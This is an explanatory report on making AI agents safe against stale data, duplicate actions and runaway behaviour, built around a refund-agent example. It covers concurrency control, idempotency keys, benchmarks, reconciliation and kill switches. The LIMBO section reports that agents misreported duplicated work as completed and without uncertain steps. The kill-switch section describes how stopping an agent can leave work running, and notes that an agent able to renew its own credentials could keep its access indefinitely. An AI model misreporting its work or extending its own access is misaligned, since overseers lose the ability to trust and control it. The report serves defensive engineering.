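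They then tried three remedies with GPT-4o, an older model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced their number from 55 to 53. An automatic detector that relied on the tools' descriptions found 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The third remedy combined two tools into one, so that the software didn't wait for the model between reading and acting. This reduced the average gap between the two steps from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

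Together, the remedies reduced the share of executed runs with the vulnerability from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is a difference of only about three, so the shorter gap is the more convincing result.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine specially built pages and five real websites whose content changed while the agent was choosing its next step. In one case, the user asks for a ticket if it costs no more than $600, and the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. All ten agents failed when data such as prices changed or when a login code expired. Three handled layout changes because they select a button by its identity in the page's code rather than its position on the screen.

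The researchers then added a check to one of the agents. Software monitored the page while the agent planned and looked for changes immediately before each action. Without the check, the agent failed in all 14 cases, and a warning in its prompt made no measurable difference. With the check, the agent made none of these mistakes in ten runs of each case. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

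However, this software stops the agent and alerts the user whenever it finds a relevant change, so the experiment measured avoided mistakes, not completed tasks. On a busy page, the agent might stop every time an advertisement refreshed. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the check and the action, compared with around ten seconds of planning.

The value of a shorter gap is easy to estimate. If someone else changes an order once every *T* hours on average, at random times, the chance of a change during a gap of *t* hours is

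P = 1 − e^(−t/T).

Suppose T is ten hours. With three minutes between the lookup and the refund, P is about 0.5%, so two of the agent's 400 daily refunds would be based on stale information. With a gap of 0.13 seconds, this would happen about once in two years. The real risk is higher, because a customer writing to the agent may also be on the phone to a clerk. The gap disappears only if the check and the write are a single step.

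### Refusing a refund because the version changed

Databases can perform that single step with a conditional write. Each order has a version number, which goes up by one with every change. A request to change the order includes the version the agent read, and the database makes the change only if that is still the current version. This is a form of optimistic concurrency control. It is "optimistic" because everyone works without waiting, and the software checks for conflicts only at the end.

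```
10:00  agent reads order 81:   version 7, paid $40, refunded $0
10:02  clerk refunds $40:      version 8, paid $40, refunded $40
10:03  agent requests refund:  $40, only if order 81 is at version 7
       database:               current version is 8, no change made
       control layer:          refund refused, current order returned
```

The database compares the version and writes the change in one indivisible step, so no clerk or other agent can change the order in between. This works only if every program that changes orders also updates the version. If the clerk's software changed the order but left the version at 7, the agent's refund would still go through.

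The control layer should also fill in the version number, using the one from the agent's last reading of the order. If the model filled it in, it might see that the current version is 8 and resend the same refund with that number. The refusal should include the current order, so that the agent can tell the customer that the clerk has already sent the money.

Another difficulty is that the order database and the payment service are separate systems. The retailer can handle this by using a conditional write to mark the refund as pending in the order database, and sending the money only if that write succeeds. A second agent would then find the order at a new version with a refund already pending. If the connection to the payment service fails, the order has to stay pending until someone finds out whether the money was sent.

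Version numbers can also cause unnecessary refusals. If a clerk corrects the customer's phone number, the order moves to version 8 although nothing about the refund has changed. A separate version number for the payment details would avoid this. The O'Reilly article instead describes software that compares individual fields just before a trade, with a tolerance for each. In its example, the software cancels the trade if the price has moved by more than 2%, the trading volume has moved by more than 15%, or the agent's holding has changed at all. The refund agent could similarly ignore a new delivery estimate but stop for any change in the amount refunded. Comparing fields is more flexible than checking a version number, but the market can still move in the short gap between the comparison and the trade.

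### Locks that expire

A lock prevents conflicts by reserving a record in advance. If the agent locks order 81 at 10:00, a clerk can't refund it at 10:02. The lock needs an expiry time, because otherwise an agent that crashed would block the order indefinitely.

However, the original problem returns if the lock expires before the agent finishes. If a two-minute lock expires at 10:02, the clerk can issue the refund, and the agent may try to issue another at 10:03 as if it still held the lock. The final write therefore needs a version check too. The lock is still useful because it makes the agent and the clerk less likely to work on the same case.

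Both methods become less efficient when agents work for a long time. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating groups of agents, points out that database transactions finish in microseconds, while a model takes seconds or minutes to respond. Locks make other agents wait all that time, and optimistic control can throw away a lot of work after a conflict.

Lyu and colleagues tested locks and optimistic control on ten sets of tasks in which agents competed for the same data. Without coordination, only 13% of the trials ended correctly. With locks, the agents were just 4% faster than when working one at a time, and each trial averaged 0.81 deadlocks, in which agents wait for each other's locks and none can continue. With optimistic control, which restarted an agent's whole task after a conflict, they were 7% slower than when working one at a time and used 83% more tokens.

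CoAgent, the researchers' own system, notifies an agent when another has changed something it read. The agent then decides which of its steps to redo, and the software reverses any writes that happened in the wrong order. The agents worked 1.4 times as fast as they would have one at a time, used 15% more tokens, and came within 5% of the correctness of working one at a time. That is a good result for long tasks, but CoAgent suits refunds poorly because the retailer usually can't reverse a refund once the customer has the money, and in a test with a cheaper model, the notified agent misjudged whether a change mattered in 5% of trials.

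The refund agent needs such a system less. Each case concerns one order and costs about 10 cents in model use, so the retailer can have the agent start again after a conflict. An agent that spends an hour changing dozens of related records is a much harder case.

### How old is too old

If a tool doesn't provide version numbers, the control layer can still limit the age of the data behind an action. The O'Reilly article suggests a maximum of 30 seconds for trading. Under that limit, the agent's 10:00 reading of order 81 would be too old at 10:03, so the control layer would make the agent read the order again. A five-minute limit would allow the duplicate refund.

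The right age limit for data depends on how quickly the data changes and how much harm a mistake could do. An account balance may need to be no more than a few seconds old, while yesterday's copy of the returns policy is usually good enough. An age limit can't guarantee that the data is still correct, so the retailer should use a conditional write wherever one is available.

There is little reason to let a model decide when to check the state again, because ordinary software can calculate the age of a reading exactly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human judges in 76 scenarios, from stock prices to published regulations, on whether an assistant should check again or rely on an earlier result, given how much time had passed. Even when every message had a timestamp, no model scored above 65% for agreement with the judges,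 where random guessing scores 50%. Newer models may do better, and the researchers found that targeted training helped.

### Read-only gates on airline bookings

Reddy and colleagues ran an airline experiment to test whether checking the database before an action helps an agent finish its work. Their gates read the current booking without writing to the database, and refuse any change that would break a rule, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket. This check matters because 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures were silent.

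With four gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate over 50 tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat of the experiment with 15 new attempts at each task produced a similar rise in success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The replication makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it used the same tasks, so the gates might help less on new ones.

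Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused an action, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Blocking a bad change preserves the chance to complete the task correctly, and the reason given for the refusal can help the agent find another approach. The study can't separate these two effects. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and never succeeded.

The gates were most useful when a customer gave false information. In one task, the customer invents a reason why a cancellation should be allowed. The gate uses the booking record, not the customer's explanation. Agents with gates handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

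The researchers also compared every refused call with the correct solution to the task. They did this for the four gates and for a fifth that they left out of the main test:

| Gate | Calls refused | Correctly refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy rules (left out) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
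| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate blocked 40 legitimate changes and only two bad ones. A gate can produce consistent results that are wrong, so the retailer should run each new gate in shadow mode and review the changes it would have blocked.

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. It was the only one of the five gates whose removal lowered the success rate, but only by 2 points. The evidence for its perfect precision is stronger than the evidence for its share of the improvement.

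The evidence for stronger models is more limited. The gain on gpt-5.2, which has not been replicated, was slightly smaller at 10.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 20.8).

Gates add little when the tools already enforce the rules. The benchmark's retail cancellation tool returns an error if an order is no longer pending, so the database stays correct and the agent finds out that something is wrong. A gate in front of it repeats that check and adds another place for bugs. On eight retail tasks, agents succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 of 64 with them. The difference could be due to chance, but one faulty gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

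The retailer should therefore put the check inside its refund tool if it controls the code, and use a gate for tools that it can't change. A gate that reads the database before a separate tool writes to it also leaves time for the data to change in between. Inside the tool, the retailer can avoid this by making the check part of a conditional write.

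## Handling an action whose outcome is unknown

The refund agent has marked a $40 refund on order 81 as pending and sent it to the payment service. Thirty seconds later, the connection times out. The agent gets the same timeout whether the network lost the request or the reply. If the request was lost, the customer has received nothing and the agent should send the request again. If the reply was lost, the customer already has the $40, and a second request will pay it twice.

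### Five outcomes behind one error

There are other possibilities too. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, distinguishes five hidden outcomes of a request:

| What happened | What the agent receives | What the ledger shows right away | Safe next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not done | Timeout or server error | No refund | Send it again |
| Done, but the reply was lost | Timeout or server error | One refund | Don't send it again |
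| Still in flight | Timeout | No refund, but one will appear later | Wait, or resend with the same key |
| Partly done | Timeout | Some of a batch of refunds | Send only the missing ones |
| Done twice | Success | Two refunds | None, because only a key on the original request could have prevented it |

An agent that checks the ledger immediately can't tell whether a request never arrived or is still waiting in a queue. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* also advises developers to treat the result of a request that returns HTTP 500, the general code for a server fault, as indeterminate. Duplicate delivery comes without warning. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that a message queue may sometimes deliver a message more than once even though the sender published it only once.

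### Checking before sending again

The obvious remedy is to verify before retrying. After an ambiguous error, the control layer checks the ledger to determine whether the refund took effect. If it did, the control layer reports success; if not, it sends the refund again. If the result is still unclear, it waits and checks again.

It is hard to decide when a "no" is justified. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as safe only if the service guarantees that repeating the same request has no further effect, or if there is proof that the original request ended without an effect and can't take effect later. A ledger that shows no refund after 30 seconds doesn't meet that standard, so the right answer is still "unknown".

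The check can also return a false "yes" if it is too broad. A search for any refund on order 81 could find an earlier partial refund, so the check should look for a $40 refund to the right card for that order.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (August 2026) tested a wrapper that combines these checks with idempotency keys. The study was small, with one model (Google's Gemini Flash-Lite), two simulated tasks and 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, method and fault level. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice.

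At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate effect from 72% to 20% in the customer task and from 76% to 20% in the invoice task. At the lowest level, it reduced the shares from 20% and 32% to zero. However, the comparison agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the experiment shows an improvement over an agent told to be careless. Two of the six reductions were also not statistically significant at the 5% level.

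In a separate test, agents that checked but never retried completed about 80% of tasks and produced duplicates in 20% of runs. Agents that checked and then retried completed about 72% of tasks and produced duplicates in 28% of runs. These differences are too small to mean much in a study of this size, but they don't support the idea that retrying after a check is harmless.

If the wrapper's algorithm runs out of attempts while the answer is still "unknown", it reports a failure. The agent might then start a new refund, or tell the customer that the refund didn't go through. The retailer should avoid this flaw by treating "unknown" as a separate result.

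### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key lets the control layer retry the refund without knowing what happened to the original request. The key is a label that the control layer sends with the refund request. The service stores the label with the result, and if the same label arrives again, it returns the stored result without paying again.

```
10:03:00  control layer sends $40 with key K1
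          service pays $40 and stores the result under K1
          network loses the reply
10:03:30  control layer records a timeout
10:03:32  control layer sends $40 with key K1 again
          service finds K1 and returns the stored result
```

The protection lasts only as long as the service stores the key. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the older version of its interface, under which Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old and then treat a repeat as a new request. The newer version has a 30-day window. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes. The same retry can therefore be safe with one payment company and cause a second payment with another.

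Stripe also compares each repeated request with the original and returns an error if their details differ. This prevents a program from using the same key by mistake for a $40 refund and then a $45 one.

### LIMBO's 25,930 graded episodes

Li, who works at Microsoft, built the LIMBO benchmark to find out whether the model, the software that runs it or the tool should be responsible for preventing duplicates. LIMBO simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its twelve kinds of task include billing several customers for an invoice and announcing a new release. A program graded each attempt at a task against a ledger of everything that took effect, and it counted a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it.

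The services differ in ways that affect recovery. Only billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys. Some searches lag two or three minutes behind the latest changes, and another social platform has no way to list its posts.

LIMBO has twelve fault types. Four are timeouts, in which the action never happens, has already happened, happens 90 seconds later or happens after a random delay of up to two hours. Two are server errors, one before the action and one after it. The other six are a half-finished batch, a double delivery and four clear failures, such as a rate limit, in which nothing happened. Li tested nine models from five companies in a simple loop. Li also ran some of them in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which are production harnesses (ready-made programs for running agents). The study has 25,930 episodes in total.

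These are the shares of episodes with a duplicate when the agents ran in the simple loop:

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, only the reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error after the action succeeded | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout, request still in flight | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

(The ninth model, the much older gpt-4.1, completed only 87% of its planned runs, so Li left it out of the combined figures.)

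The frontier models handled lost replies well because they usually checked before resending a request. Checking did not work when the original request was still in flight, because the models found nothing and sent a second request before the original took effect.

The 74% rate for double delivery mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's tools lack keys, and it would differ with other tools. An agent can't react to a fault that looks like success, and all eight models had nearly the same rate. None of these percentages estimates how often duplicates occur in practice, because Li caused the faults deliberately.

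Surprisingly, agents were safer when they had no way to check whether an action had happened. When the action had happened or was about to, frontier models duplicated 13% of the writes they couldn't look up afterwards, compared with 28% to 31% of the ordinary writes they could. If they couldn't look up a write, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened. When they could look it up, they trusted the result even if it was out of date.

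The harness made little difference. With the same models and faults, the three production harnesses produced duplicates in 27% to 30% of episodes, and the simple loop produced them in 26%. Li gave all of them the same introductory instructions and limited them to the simulated tools where possible, which may have hidden some differences.

The agents' own reports were of little use in finding duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes had at least one duplicate. The agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% it also listed no action whose outcome was uncertain. A manager who read only the refund agent's summaries would have no reason to look for a second payment.

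### Why checking can't guarantee a single payment

Li also proves that no agent can avoid the failures with in-flight requests by checking alone. Suppose a refund without a key times out, then either never happens or happens after a delay of *d*. Let *L* be the time the ledger takes to show a completed refund.

1. If the refund never happens, the agent can complete its task only by sending it again. Suppose it always does so within a time *T* of the timeout.
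2. Now suppose that *d* is longer than *T* + *L*. Until the agent resends, every reading of the ledger is the same in both worlds.
3. The agent acts only on what it can observe, so it also resends in the world where the original is merely late.
4. The original then takes effect as well, and the customer receives two refunds.

For example, if the agent always resends within ten minutes and the ledger lags by one minute, a refund that takes effect after twelve minutes causes a duplicate. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because the information doesn't exist yet when it has to decide. The agent can avoid the duplicate only by risking never paying, getting information from elsewhere or relying on a guaranteed maximum delay. If the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than *D* after a timeout, the agent can wait for *D* + *L*, where *L* is the ledger's lag, then read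 the ledger once and act safely.

Idempotency keys are enough to make a refund happen exactly once if the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The control layer keeps sending the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it. The refund happens at most once because every copy of the request has the same key, and at least once because the control layer doesn't stop until the service confirms it.

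Real services don't always meet those conditions. The proof assumes that the service keeps every key permanently, but Stripe may delete one after a day. Stripe's older interface also stores errors. If the original request returned HTTP 500, every repeat with that key returns the same 500, even if Stripe has since repaired the operation and completed the refund. In that case, the control layer can't determine the outcome by resending the request.

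An agent also needs a way to resume a multi-step operation after an interruption. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) interrupted four such operations and counted only the trials that the agent could complete when no fault occurred. Agents that sent a key with each call recovered in none of 315 trials. Agents that checked first recovered in 26%, all of them in a cloud deployment whose state they could inspect. In another operation, an interrupted change to a code repository left behind a lock file that made every later attempt fail. Refunding an order is a single step, but an agent that also restocks the item and cancels its delivery needs a record of each step.

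### What keys, waiting and automatic retries achieve

To measure the effect of keys, Li changed the simulated services so that every write that could cause a duplicate accepted a key. The share of faulty episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4% across four models. It fell from 61% to 9% for in-flight requests and from 74% to 7% for double delivery. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes, with no instruction to use them beyond the tools' descriptions.

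The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused keys. None of the 432 in-flight requests that agents resent with the original key produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the agent had sent the original request without a key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. In two others the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both produced duplicates. Sanjana Gopnal Swamy's *IdempotencyBench* (2026) had also found, using scripted agents that follow a fixed program, that keys prevent duplicates only if they stay the same across retries.

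Sah and colleagues offer independent support. In their tests of lost replies with two commercial models, keys raised the recovery rate only modestly, to 33%, because most of the simulated services ignored them. When every service honored the keys, recovery rose to 97% with no duplicates. In most of the remaining failures, the model gave an empty or invalid answer before calling any tool.

Waiting is the alternative when a service has no keys. Li tested software that held back a repeated request for a set time and then checked again. Exactly-once success in this comparison means that the agent completed the task and nothing happened more often than it should:

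| Method | Success, 90-second delay | Success, random delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time with random delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting works very well when the delay is short and known, and it works better than keys as agents actually use them. It works much less well when a few requests take far longer than the rest. Even an hour's wait was too short in 18% of the random cases.

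The agents' own attempts to wait were worse. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending an in-flight request created a duplicate. They mostly waited for the search delay given in the tool's description, such as two minutes, but counted from the timeout instead of from when the action took effect. If the action took effect 90 seconds after the request was sent, it wouldn't appear in search until 210 seconds after sending. An agent that timed out at 30 seconds and then waited two minutes would search at 150 seconds, a minute too early.

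Automatic retries in client software do the most damage. Many programs that connect to online services resend a request after a timeout. When Li added up to three such retries to every call, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because each lost reply triggered a duplicate before the model received any error. Stripe's software can attach a key to its automatic retries, which makes them safe. The retailer should check whether its other tools do the same, and turn off automatic retries where they don't.

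A protective layer can also make an agent less careful. In one control, Li told the model that the software would check before any repeat. With that message, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol asked the human operator in 3% of in-flight cases, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The message was falsely reassuring because the check couldn't detect a request still in flight.

### Whether better models make keys unnecessary

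The 0.5% figure might suggest that retailers can simply wait for better models, and there is a good case for doing so with faults that reading the ledger can resolve. For lost replies, misleading server errors and half-finished batches, Li estimated that the choice of AI model accounted for 53% of the differences in duplicates that a statistical model could explain, and the tool's rules for 30%.

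Even there, how often the models duplicated an action depended partly on the prompt. Every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When that sentence was removed, the frontier models' duplicate rate on these faults rose from 4% to 7%, and the weaker models' rate rose from 29% to 51%. A customer who writes "please refund my order" will rarely add such a sentence, but the retailer can put it in the agent's standing instructions.

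For requests that were in flight or delivered twice, the tool's rules contributed 81% and the model only 8%. Li separated these cases after seeing that the original analysis mixed two different problems, so the split is exploratory, but the proof supports it.

Better judgment helps somewhat. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra duplicated 25% of in-flight requests, while the other frontier models duplicated between 46% and 72%. In one recorded run, gpt-6-astra asked the operator what had happened instead of resending a post. Agents that never resent an in-flight request had duplicates in only 1% of 84 episodes. A model can therefore improve by learning when to stop, but someone else must then check whether the customer received the money. No model can prevent a double delivery on a tool without keys, so better models don't remove the need for the control with these faults, and a retailer can't tell in advance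 which kind of fault it will get.

### What should go into the key

A key protects a refund only if every retry has the same one and every separate refund has a different one. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* gives this formula:

key = hash(agent ID, action type, payload, time bucket).

The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is the period in which the request falls. The wrapper can retry safely because it calculates the key once and passes it to each attempt. Problems arise when the model makes a new tool call for the same refund or the agent restarts, because the software then calculates the key again.

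Suppose each bucket lasts five minutes. The agent requests a refund at 10:04:50 and retries at 10:05:20. The two requests fall into different buckets and get different keys, so the service issues both refunds. If the original request comes at a random time, a retry 30 seconds later falls into the next bucket 10% of the time.

Longer buckets make that error rarer but make the service more likely to merge two legitimate refunds, so no length avoids both errors. If a customer returns two identical $15 mugs from one order, the agent may properly issue two $15 refunds a minute apart. Both have the same content and fall in the same bucket, so the service treats the second as a repeat and the customer loses $15. With a day-long bucket, a 30-second retry would almost never cross a boundary, but the service would merge all identical refunds that day.

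The agent ID causes another problem. If one copy of the agent crashes and another takes over its case, the new copy's ID produces a new key.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends using a hash of the workflow ID, task type and request body as the key. This is better because the hash doesn't depend on the clock or on which copy is running. But rewording the reason for a refund still changes the hash, as it does in a repeat detector, and the refunds for the two mugs are still treated as one if they belong to the same workflow. UndoBench's keys also assume that two identical calls in a task are one action.

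The content of a request can't reveal whether it is a retry. In *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs*, Amazon's Malcolm Featonby points out that a customer who sends two identical requests for a server may want two servers. Amazon therefore prefers the caller to supply an identifier that shows whether it intends a new request or a retry.

### One key per intended action

The retailer can give each intended refund its own record and its own random key. Suppose its returns system assigns a number to every returned item. The agent requests a refund for return 5512, and the control layer looks up the key:

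When an agent requests a refund for return 5512, the system finds the refund's record or creates one, in a single indivisible step. If the record is new, the system saves a random key and the exact request, marks the record PENDING, and then sends the request. If the record already exists, the system checks its status. It returns the saved result for DONE, answers "in progress" for PENDING, and answers "outcome unknown, being checked" for UNKNOWN.

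after a timeout, server error or restart:
    mark the unfinished record UNKNOWN
    if the key is still valid: resend the saved request and key
    otherwise: send the record to reconciliation
```

The two mugs have separate return numbers, so they get separate keys. A second request for return 5512 gets the original key, even if the model words it differently or another copy of the agent makes it. The control layer has to save the key before it sends the money, or a crash between the two steps would lose the key. It also has to resend the saved request exactly, since Stripe rejects a repeat with different details.

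Some refunds, such as $10 for a late delivery, have no return number. For these, the control layer can create a number when the agent opens the refund, and block another refund on the same order until the outcome of the first is known. A customer with two valid claims may then have to wait for the second refund.

There is good reason not to let the model handle the key, because the name of a field can affect whether it retries with the correct one. In *RetryBench*, Liu and colleagues gave models the correct key for a timed-out request along with an unrelated one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed the retry with the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the unrelated key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two related models chose correctly every time. The tests covered four simple tasks with the models' reasoning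 turned off.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also make it repeat an action. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank, then crashed the agent and restored it to a point before the transfer. In all ten trials, the agent generated a new reference number and the bank paid again. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicate payments. A random number works well as a key only if the control layer stores it somewhere that a restore doesn't rewind.

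If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the designer of the control layer has to choose between risking a duplicate action and risking a missed one. AWS offers durable execution software that can resume interrupted programs, and it advises developers to run card charges and text messages at most once, with retries disabled. The customer may then receive nothing until somebody checks. This is sensible for refunds, but an email confirming a refund can be retried because a second copy does little harm.

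### Reconciling with the ledger

Some outcomes will remain unknown, and the agent will also report some duplicates as successes. Reconciliation finds both by comparing the control layer's log with the payment ledger:

| Log | Ledger | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Done | One refund | Nothing |
| Unknown | One refund | Mark it done and settle the amount reserved from the budget |
| Unknown | No refund | Keep the reservation and check again later |
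| Done | No refund | Check again later, then investigate |
| One intended refund | Two refunds | Treat it as a duplicate |
| No entry | One refund | Find out whether a clerk issued it or the agent bypassed the control layer |

Amount and time aren't enough to match the two records reliably, because the two $15 refunds for the mugs would look alike. Stripe recommends putting the company's own identifier in the request's metadata, a field for extra information, and the retailer can use the return number. Stripe also sends automatic messages, called webhooks, when something changes, so the retailer may learn of a completed refund even if it never got a reply to its request.

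The timing of the check is a compromise between accuracy and speed. A check after one minute may miss a refund that is still being processed, and a person who takes its absence as proof of failure will cause the duplicate that the control layer avoided. A check after several days leaves the customer waiting. The retailer could check each unknown refund after five minutes and then every hour, and resend it with its original key in the meantime.

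The key's expiry sets a deadline for those retries. Suppose a refund times out at 6 p.m. on Friday and a clerk looks at it at 9 a.m. on Monday. Stripe may have deleted the key as early as 6 p.m. on Saturday. After the first 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one until the company knows what happened. The system therefore has to retry automatically within the first 24 hours, and the clerk's job on Monday is to investigate.

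The retailer should also compare every refund each day, including those the log marks as done, because a double delivery leaves no error in the log. A program can match 400 refunds in moments, so people only need to handle the exceptions. A clerk who spends five minutes on each would need about 85 minutes for the 17 or so unknown refunds from an hour's outage.

Reconciliation finds a duplicate only after the money has gone, and it doesn't recover the money. It also can't show that a refund was justified, since a refund for goods the customer kept will still match the log. Some cases may never resolve by themselves. Stripe tries to repair failed operations after an incident but doesn't promise to resolve them all, and it tells companies that can't find out the outcome to contact its support staff before repeating the payment. Order 81 has to stay pending until the support staff answer.

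## Stopping a running agent and repairing its effects

A faulty agent keeps issuing new refunds while people investigate the old ones, so the retailer can't wait for Stripe's support staff as it could with a single pending refund. The retailer has to stop the agent, find out what the agent has already started and repair what it can.

### Five ways to stop, and what keeps running

The narrowest stop blocks a single tool, which a circuit breaker can do automatically. The broadest shuts down every agent the company runs.

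| Stop | What ends | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Block one tool | New calls to that tool | The agent, its other tools, and refunds the payment service has already accepted |
| Suspend one agent | The agent's loop | Queued jobs, scheduled tasks, sub-agents that run as separate programs, and other copies of the agent |
| Revoke its credentials | New requests under that identity | The loop, requests already accepted, and anything that uses another login |
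| Cut its access to the model | New decisions by the model | Tool calls the model has already written, queued jobs and scheduled tasks |
| Shut down the fleet | Every agent on the company's list | Payments already sent, scheduled tasks on other systems, and any agent missing from the list |

If a retailer's agent has queued 50 refunds and scheduled a nightly program that pays customers $10 for each late delivery, suspending the agent or cutting off its model won't stop either one, because ordinary software runs both. Revoking the agent's payment credentials stops both if they use those credentials and the payment service checks them on every request. Some services accept a login token until it expires, so revocation can take a while to work. The retailer should therefore block all payouts first, including store credit, and then suspend the agent.

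None of these ways of stopping an agent recalls a payment. An opinion article in Gulf News points out that once an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. A dashboard that shows no activity may only mean that the agent has stopped, while connected services are still carrying out its earlier instructions.

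The same article reports August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough. Emergency controls may also need to restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the infrastructure that runs its model. The centre also recommends giving agents only the access their tasks need and monitoring for attempts to gain more.

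Revoking credentials works best when each agent has its own. Microsoft distinguishes agents that use an employee's delegated access from agents with their own credentials. If the refund agent uses a clerk's login, revoking that login also locks out the clerk. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues for revoking one agent's access instead of shutting everything down, because a large company may run thousands of models, agents and services on shared infrastructure. That is a good reason to try revoking one agent's access first, but it only works if staff know which agent is at fault.

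Credentials can also expire by themselves, as a security researcher recommends in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. If the refund agent's credentials last 15 minutes and only the control layer can renew them, the agent loses access within 15 minutes of the last renewal. If the agent could renew them itself, it could keep its access indefinitely.

### How much happens before the stop

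The number of actions an agent takes after a fault begins is roughly

actions = action rate × (detection time + stopping time) + actions in flight.

Detection time runs from the start of the fault to the order to stop, so it includes the time people spend deciding. Stopping time runs from the order until the agent can't start another action. Actions in flight are those the agent has started but that haven't finished, such as the 50 queued refunds.

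An agent that makes 5 calls a second and takes 35 seconds to stop makes 175 calls in that time. If detection takes ten minutes, the agent makes 3,000 more before the stop begins. The runaway refund agent issues one refund every two seconds, or about 18 in 35 seconds, worth roughly $790. Ten minutes of detection adds 300 refunds, worth $13,500. Halving the detection time would save the retailer $6,750, while stopping the agent instantly would save only about $790. Refunds left in the queue add another $2,250 unless someone empties it.

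The formula assumes a steady rate, but an agent that starts sub-agents can speed up. It also counts actions without measuring the harm each one does. If the first bad call deletes a database, stopping the agent afterward will not help.

### OpenAI's Control Room

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping work in its research infrastructure. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that it can stop any experiment with OpenAI's models in 35 seconds. Each research job gets an ID and sends it with every request to a model. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room before it responds. After a person or a monitoring system ends the job, the engines refuse its requests, whichever model it uses.

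A stopped job can continue for up to 35 seconds because the system caches authorizations to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the code for each job and change it often, while all the jobs share a few routes to the models. The stop therefore works even on a job with broken code. Control Room also fails closed, which means that if it goes down, the engines reject every request until it returns. A fault in this one service can thus halt model work across the research infrastructure. OpenAI had already turned on the fail-closed setting for research with frontier models and was extending it to the rest.

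Control Room cuts off the model but does not stop the rest of the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may continue without new model output, so a command that an agent has already started could presumably finish. Control Room also doesn't cover the systems that serve OpenAI's customers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that those systems are more centralized and have their own ways to take models down. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, which, according to CIOL, has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

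### Products from CrowdStrike and Microsoft

A company that uses agents but does not build them can buy a similar control. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced its AI Kill Switch in November. An administrator can terminate an agent, block it from restarting on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. The software logs each of these steps, but none of them reverses what the agent has already done.

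The first version also does less than its name suggests. It terminates agents at CrowdStrike's gateway, and the company promises that it will "soon" terminate them on the computers where they run. According to CrowdStrike's undated product page *Falcon Guardian AIDR*, the gateway cuts off chosen AI models and providers, and stops by type of agent are still to come. If that is still accurate, a retailer that cuts off a provider to stop its refund agent also stops every other agent that reaches that provider through the gateway.

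An agent that runs a model on its own machine can reach that model without the gateway. CrowdStrike uses this point to criticize competitors whose tools watch only the network, but it applies equally to a stop at the gateway. Other vendors already claim that their products are more selective. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, Straiker and JetStream Security sell tools that disable individual agents, and Trust3 AI's product can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls too low.

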